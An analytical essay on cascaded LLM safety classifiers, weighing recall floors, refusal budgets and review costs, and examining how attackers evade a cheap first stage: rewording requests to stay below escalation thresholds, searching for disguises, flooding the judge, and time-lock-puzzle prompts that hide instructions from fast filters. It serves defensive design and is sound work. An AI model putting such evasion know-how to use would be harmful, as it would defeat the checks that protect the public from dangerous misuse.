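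Anthropic also set a recall floor for the first stage of its first cascade, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured recall on attacks, which are closer to what the safeguard has to catch. That is probably the better choice for a jailbreak detector, though it only covers attacks Anthropic already knows about. A recall floor also doesn't limit the escalation rate, which in this case was about 10% of traffic.

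For the judge, Anthropic used a refusal budget instead. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which fixes the false positive rate and catches as much as possible within it. It suits the judge because a flag at that stage affects a user. WildChat is public and doesn't change, so Anthropic could hold several generations of classifiers to the same standard. However, the budget doesn't guarantee any particular recall. If the judge missed every instance of a new type of attack, the refusal rate would look just as good as before.

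Google's weighted error is the only one of these methods that explicitly weights misses against false alarms, so outsiders can dispute the weighting. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the false positive rate but found them confusing, because a tiny change in a classifier could push it over the limit and abruptly change its score. However, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss under their weights depends on how rare harm is. At the example's rate of 1 in 100,000, a miss would count as much as about 10,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts, ten times as many as at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A developer who used Google's weights on a service with a different harm rate would therefore be making a different trade-off between misses and false alarms.

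It is sensible for most developers to set a minimum recall on realistic attacks for the first stage and a limit on refusals for the judge, then check both against the cost of each additional catch. If lowering the threshold another step costs $600 per additional catch, the minimum recall is probably too low for a weapons classifier. If it costs $90,000, the money would probably be better spent on a better judge.

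### Measuring recall when harm is rare

Every method above depends on recall, which developers can barely measure on real traffic. They can easily measure the escalation rate by running the cascade in shadow deployment and counting the exchanges it escalates. To measure recall, they also have to find the harmful exchanges that the first stage didn't flag.

At the 5% setting, 3 harmful exchanges a day are among the 9.5 million that are not sent to the judge. Sending a random 1% of those to the judge would cost the developer $950 a day and find one missed exchange about every five weeks. Measuring a recall of 97% to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 harmful exchanges. To find that many, the developer would have to judge all traffic for 11 days, at a cost of $1.1 million, even if the judge made no mistakes. A real judge would miss some of them, and the count would leave out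 any attack that gets past both classifiers.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is cheaper. Two of the three missed exchanges are in the next 10% of scores, so spending the $950 there would find one about every six days. But this gives no information about harmful exchanges that the first stage confidently scored as harmless, which are the most worrying misses.

Developers therefore measure recall on collections of harmful examples, which are usually too small to give a precise estimate of what it costs to catch the last few attacks. If the recall figures in the worked example came from a test set of 300 attacks, the step from 97% to 99% would represent six more attacks caught. A count of six is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 13, so catching each additional attack in that step could cost anywhere from about $2,600 to $15,000. For the final step, from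 escalating 15% of traffic to escalating all of it, the count would be three and the range about $32,000 to $460,000.

These ranges account only for sampling error and assume that real attacks resemble the test set. That assumption often fails even for harmless traffic, which is much easier to collect. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set both the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic the last-generation system refused nearly twice as often. Some of that difference may come from the different models they guarded, but two systems with the same refusal rate on a public dataset can clearly have different rates in production.

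Kramár and colleagues prepared for this problem by deliberately using different kinds of data to choose thresholds and to test them. For ordinary short prompts, they chose thresholds on requests unrelated to coding and tested them on coding requests. This is a better test than drawing both sets from one source, though it covers only the kinds of change the researchers thought of.

### Delay, reviewers and harms without a price

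Escalated users may have to wait for the judge. A cascade delays only a small share of inputs, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note, but the rule should still count the delay as a cost. If the judge takes two seconds and users' time is worth $18 an hour, the wait adds a cent to each escalation, as much as the judge itself costs. Like wrong refusals, the delays repeatedly affect the same people.

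Human review is harder to include because a developer can't add reviewers at short notice. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the 5% setting in the example produces about 5,100 flags a day. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them takes 53 people working eight-hour days, and the 15% setting would take 157. OpenAI's reviewers are experts in biological threats, who are scarce. When there are more flags than reviewers can read, a lower threshold may reduce the number of dangerous users they find, unless they start with the most suspicious cases. Human review is in effect a third stage with a fixed capacity, and it needs its own escalation threshold.

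H, the cost of a missed exchange, is the hardest number to estimate. For spam or insults, a developer could work it out from complaints and lost customers. For help with a biological weapon, it is the chance that one answer enables an attack that would not otherwise succeed, multiplied by the damage of that attack. Suppose the damage would be $100 billion. If one missed exchange in a million enables such an attack, H is $100,000, and the judge should read all traffic even at $94,400 per catch. If it is one in 100 million, H is $1,000 and the 5% setting is enough. Neither calculation includes wrong refusals. Nobody can tell from data which probability is right, and the two lead to judging costs that differ by a factor of 20.

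Counting each miss separately is also questionable if, as OpenAI assumes, someone building a biological weapon needs many answers. A cascade that misses a random 3% of harmful exchanges is then much safer than one that misses every harmful exchange from 3% of attackers, although both have 97% recall. The rule also treats a harmful exchange's score as fixed, but an attacker can work to lower it.

The developer who sets the threshold pays for the judge and loses customers over wrong refusals, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore set the threshold too high, even if it knew every probability exactly. This gives regulators and outside auditors a reason to ask for the escalation rate and first-stage recall at several thresholds, since a single recall figure doesn't show how much it would have cost the developer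 to catch more attacks.

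## Whether attackers can target the cheap first stage

In a one-sided cascade, an attacker can avoid the judge by rewording a request until its first-stage score is too low to trigger escalation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised this objection to their own design, warning that if an attacker makes a weak model certain that a prompt is harmless, "it will never be seen by the stronger model". They add that a first stage only slightly worse than the judge on ordinary data could still give attackers a significant advantage if it is easier to attack.

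### Classifiers in series and in parallel

A one-sided cascade runs its classifiers in series, so its miss rate can't be lower than the first stage's, however good the judge is.

A developer could instead run both classifiers on everything and let either one block. An attacker would then have to get the same exchange past both of them. The bounds in this table hold for any mix of attacks, whether or not the two classifiers make the same mistakes:

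| | In series | In parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses an exchange if | both flag it | either flags it |
| The attacker has to fool | either one | both |
| Miss rate | at least the higher of the two | at most the lower of the two |
| False positive rate | at most the lower of the two | at least the higher of the two |
| Compute, if the judge uses 100 times as much and the first stage escalates 5% | 6 units | 101 units |

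Running the classifiers in parallel saves no compute, and it also turns every first-stage flag into a refusal. A first stage that flags 5% of harmless traffic works well in a cascade, but in parallel it would make the system refuse one harmless exchange in 20. The developer would have to raise the first stage's threshold until it flagged almost no traffic, and it would then catch far fewer attacks.

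Running classifiers in parallel doesn't make a safeguard robust either. Anthropic's previous system had an input classifier and an output classifier, each of which could stop an exchange on its own. Red-teamers still broke it about twice as often per query as they broke the single exchange classifier that replaced it.

A two-sided cascade has the same weakness as a one-sided cascade because the first stage still releases everything below the lower threshold. Anthropic's averaging of the two scores moves partway towards a parallel design, but it applies only to exchanges that the probe escalates.

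### Why average recall says little about an attacker

A recall of 97% doesn't show whether the misses are random or always fall on the same attacks. Suppose a classifier recognises 97 out of 100 equally common disguises and always misses the other three. An attacker who tries the disguises in random order needs about 25 attempts on average to find one that works. From then on, the classifier's recall against that person is zero. If the developer fixes two of the three misses, average recall rises to 99%, but the search only doubles to about 50 attempts, and attackers can skip it once somebody publishes the remaining disguise.

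Real classifiers fall between these extremes. An attacker who finds a disguise that gets past the first stage still needs the guarded model to understand the request, agree to answer it and give a useful answer. Disguises often make the answers worse. Still, first-stage recall on a test set is weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker, because a test set can't measure how long that attacker would need to search for a disguise that works.

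### How harmless an attack has to look

The simplest reply to the objection is that the escalation threshold can be very low. An attack then has to look like ordinary traffic to avoid escalation, whereas it could avoid refusal by a classifier acting alone just by looking less suspicious than the most extreme exchanges.

An idealised example shows how much this helps. Suppose first-stage scores follow a normal distribution and undisguised attacks score 5 standard deviations above harmless exchanges on average. Disguises lower the attacks' average score. The table compares two thresholds. One flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, which might suit a classifier that refuses people directly. The other flags 5.5%, about the share that Anthropic's production probe escalates.

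| Average score of the attack, in standard deviations above harmless traffic | Missed if 0.1% of harmless traffic is flagged | Missed if 5.5% is flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (no disguise) | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 54% | 8% |
| 2 | 86% | 34% |
| 0 (indistinguishable from harmless) | 99.9% | 94.5% |

The low threshold helps a great deal against poor and middling disguises but hardly at all in the last row, where the first stage can't distinguish attacks from harmless traffic. Lowering the threshold further would catch more of these attacks only in proportion to the extra traffic sent to the judge.

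So the reply works as long as attacks have some detectable effect on the first-stage score. Whether they do depends heavily on the classifier. GuardChain missed 60% of attacks from unfamiliar sources, even though those attacks weren't written to evade it.

Very low thresholds also cause problems when a flag has consequences for the user. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands flagged requests to a less capable model, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this at launch. In a cascade where a flag only leads to a closer check, the developer would just have to run the judge once for such a question.

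### Probes and checks during the answer

An activation probe uses the guarded model's own representation of a request, so it may recover some of the parity with that model that a lightweight first stage gives up, with almost no extra compute. The recovery is only partial because the model could fully understand a new kind of dangerous request but represent it in a way that the probe's learned weights don't detect. A jailbreak could also change that representation and lower the probe's score.

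Outsiders can't run a probe without the guarded model's activations, so they have to test disguised requests on the developer's service. If the first stage is a public model, such as GLiNER Guard's encoder, an attacker can download it and test against it in private. Retraining the model on private data would make tests on the public version less informative.

Probes are still vulnerable to people who adapt to them. In Google's automated red-teaming test, the selected probe missed about 42% of attacks when used alone, even though the attacking model wrote each prompt in a single pass. Kramár and colleagues had first let the attacker revise its prompts after feedback, but this didn't work significantly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 21% of the same attacks, so a one-sided cascade of the two would miss at least 42% at that probe threshold, and at least 21% even if it escalated everything.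 Kramár and colleagues also cite work arguing that greatly reducing the success of adaptive attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

In Anthropic's cascades, the first stage keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes its answer, so an attack has to stay below the escalation threshold throughout. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that requests scattered through a long prompt often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the response tended to bring the pieces together.

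If each of ten paragraphs in an answer had an independent 20% chance of triggering escalation, the answer would have an 89% chance of being escalated. The actual chance is lower because a disguise that works on the first paragraph will often work on the second. A flag may also come after the user has read something useful. On their fixed test set, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they note may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

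Cascades that classify only prompts, such as the ones in Google's study and in Anthropic's 2025 study, don't get these later chances at all.

### Random escalation, account review and patching

With random escalation, the developer sends the judge everything that scores above the threshold and a random sample of everything below it, so an attacker can't be certain that a low score will avoid the judge. If a cascade normally escalates 5.5% of traffic, judging 1% of the rest raises the escalation rate to about 6.4%, which increases the cost of judging by about 17%.

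Suppose an attacker has found a disguise that always gets past the first stage, but the judge also reads a random 1% of exchanges and catches 90% of the disguised ones it reads. Each disguised exchange then has a 0.9% chance of being caught, which is almost no protection against someone who needs only one answer. The chance of at least one catch rises to about 9% over 10 exchanges and about 84% over 200. If OpenAI is right that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, a small random sample could be quite effective against someone trying to build one.

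Unlike randomising between two thresholds, random escalation only adds checks, so each time an attacker repeats a request, the developer gets another chance to catch it. But the judge has to be able to recognise the disguise, and when it does, the developer has to do more than refuse that one request. The developer should also review the account's earlier conversations and use the example to retrain the first stage.

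Account review also makes searching for a disguise riskier, because most attempts fail and failures leave a record. In Anthropic's bounty data, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted queries as red-teaming only if they came from users with a classifier refusal rate above 5%. The production system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so every counted participant had at least 100 times the usual rate. Together they must have triggered nearly 10,000 refusals, and they found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic wanted these participants to continue, but it could ban an attacker outside the program with a similar record long before the attacker found a vulnerability.

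Reviewing accounts with high refusal rates probably does more to stop an ordinary attacker than a slightly better first stage, because finding a disguise that works requires failed attempts, which count against the account. But an attacker can try to avoid review by spreading the attempts over many accounts, or by practising on another company's model and hoping the disguise transfers. Biologists and security researchers will also have high refusal rates for innocent reasons.

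Patching limits how long attackers can keep using a disguise that works. A probe is convenient to patch because it trains quickly enough for Anthropic to test several versions at once.

Anthropic had to patch Fable 5 in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. According to the company's statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the government believed it knew a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic understood that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the results were minor and that other public models could produce them without a bypass.

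The models were available again by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This repaired a known weakness quickly and effectively, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle the next one. If the remaining 1% got through at random, someone who could retry freely would have an even chance of success after about 69 attempts, so the patch still needs to be backed by account review.

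Anthropic concedes in its statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aims to make such jailbreaks take a lot of resources to develop and to detect successful ones quickly. For this reason it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy it says has real downsides with customers. This kind of record is more important for a cascade than for a single classifier, because the judge records no verdict on an attack that the first stage releases.

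### What the red-teaming can settle

Anthropic's first cascade and the single exchange classifier had almost the same number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. If attackers could easily exploit the first stage, the cascade's rate should have been higher. But with only five vulnerabilities in one system and two in the other, the agreement is partly luck. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about one sixth to about ten, so the cascade could have been much harder to break or ten times as easy.

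The cascade's high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, compared with 100 hours for the single classifier's one universal jailbreak. This fits the idea that a weaker first stage shortens the search, but the evidence is weak because the attacks differed in scope. The 33-hour figure averages five attacks, none of which worked on all eight questions, while the 100-hour figure comes from a single attack that did.

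The judge also changed between the two systems, so the comparison can't isolate the first stage. A developer could settle the question with little work by taking the successful attacks that never reached the judge and running the judge on those exchanges. If the judge flags most of them, the first stage is the weak point. If it clears them too, escalation wouldn't have stopped the attacks. A few dozen such checks would be better evidence on the structural objection than the vulnerability rates are. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report which stage each successful attack got past.

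### Certified classifiers lose their guarantee in a cascade

Theoretical work shows more clearly the risk of relying on separate tests of each stage. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers that come with certificates. A certificate proves that no change to the image below a set size would alter the classifier's label. Their cascade runs these classifiers in a fixed order and uses the first certified answer. If no answer can be certified, it uses the last classifier's answer.

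Researchers have proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even if every certificate from its members is true. Suppose classifier A can't certify its answer for an image of a 7, so classifier B decides. B answers "7" and certifies that no tiny change to the image would alter its answer. An attacker then makes a tiny change that lets A certify the answer "1". B would still answer "7", and neither classifier's certificate is false, but the cascade now answers "1" because A comes first.

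The claimed certified accuracy of one cascade for handwritten digits was 96%, but only 11% of its answers were both correct and able to withstand the researchers' attack. Its best single member had a certified accuracy of nearly 96%. Cascades under attack did worse than their best member's certified accuracy in 7 of the 15 settings, so the paper's introduction overstates its results when it says this almost always happened. The cascade stayed ahead in the other eight settings, seven of which used small photographs, although a stronger attack might have changed that.

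Mangal and colleagues also give a safe alternative in which all the classifiers vote. The system certifies the winning label only if its certified votes exceed the total of all uncertified votes and the certified votes for any other label. A small change to the input can't reverse a certified result, because only uncertified votes can switch. Like other parallel designs, this requires running every classifier on every input.

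The theorem covers cascades in which the first certified classifier decides, and attackers who make small, bounded changes. Two-sided safeguards and GLiNER Guard resemble this most closely, because a confident first-stage answer is final. But the theorem doesn't prove that these safeguards are weak, because they have no certificates and a jailbreak can rewrite an entire prompt. A one-sided cascade could offer a valid guarantee for a harmful input if the first stage and the judge both certified their flags, since no small change would then get the input past either of them.

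Researchers have also tried to strengthen the routing decision. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) studies systems that learn which of several models or experts should handle each input. Its attacks significantly reduced the performance of existing systems, but its new method for learning the deferral rule kept performance high. This suggests training a safeguard's first stage on attacks designed to avoid escalation.

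### Filters that run faster than the model

The second theoretical result comes from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that for some models, any filter that reads only the prompt and runs significantly faster than the model is unable to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors. In the best-known kind, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to start with r and square it t times in a row, taking the remainder after each squaring. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so can reduce the exponent modulo (7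 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Since 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4, the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large t.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction that can be unlocked by solving a puzzle, and hides both the puzzle and the instruction in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

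If a cascade's first stage can't distinguish these harmful prompts from innocent ones, it must escalate both at nearly the same rate. A filter that escalates 5% of innocent prompts would then escalate about 5% of the harmful ones, which is no better than escalating at random. Even with a perfect judge, the cascade would catch at most about 5% of them.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Time-lock puzzles have to exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The filter can query the model during training but has no access to its weights or activations. Most importantly, Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for such puzzles and follows the instructions hidden in them. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, and give the example of a flaw in Ethereum contracts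 that cost over $60 million in 2016.

The theorem covers cascades whose first stage is a separate, faster prompt classifier, such as GuardChain or a prompt-only topic filter. It doesn't cover activation probes or first stages that also read the answer, such as Anthropic's exchange classifiers. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which applies even to filters that use more computation than the model. But it assumes that no efficient filter could recognise the answers as harmful. Instructions for a weapon have to make sense to the person who will follow them, so a capable judge should usually be able to recognise them.

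Two further theorems show that no efficient prompt filter works when the model shares a secret key with a malicious user or has a public key that the user can exploit. Both apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, so they matter more to someone filtering an untrusted model than to a developer guarding its own.

Ball and colleagues prove that external filters can't work for every possible model. Their conclusion that such filters can't make AI safe is broader than this proof supports. In practice, the more computation a model can use on a prompt before it answers, the more a quick filter may miss, and current reasoning models can use a lot. This favours probes, exchange classifiers and other first stages that use the model's internal computation or its output.

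### Flooding the judge

An attacker can also send large numbers of exchanges that look suspicious enough to score high in the first stage. The cascade then has to run its judge on all of them, which raises the developer's costs and makes other users whose exchanges are escalated wait.

The usual formula for a cascade's compute leaves out floods of traffic designed to trigger escalation, because it treats harmful traffic as negligible. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and escalates 5.5%, so the judge reads 55,000. If an attacker adds 50,000 exchanges that all trigger escalation, traffic rises by only 5%, but the judge's work rises by 91%. If the judge already read every exchange, its work would rise by only 5%. The more compute a cascade saves, the larger the relative increase from a flood, although the cascade still uses far less compute than judging all traffic.

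When a flood of escalated exchanges overwhelms the judge, how the system handles the backlog matters more than the bill. If it releases unreviewed exchanges after a time limit, attackers can use a flood to get past the safeguard. If it refuses them, attackers can deny service to biologists and programmers whose harmless questions also need the judge. Holding exchanges in a queue avoids both outcomes but adds delay. For weapons-related content, refusal or delay is clearly safer than release, and the developer should test that the system behaves this way under load.

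Limiting the escalations each account can cause would stop a simple flood, and charging for each request makes a larger one expensive. Human reviewers are harder to protect. If 10,000 flags from a flood reach the same queue as five from a real attacker, the reviewers may not get to those five for days. Grouping flags by account would let them dismiss much of the flood at once, unless the attacker spreads it over thousands of accounts.
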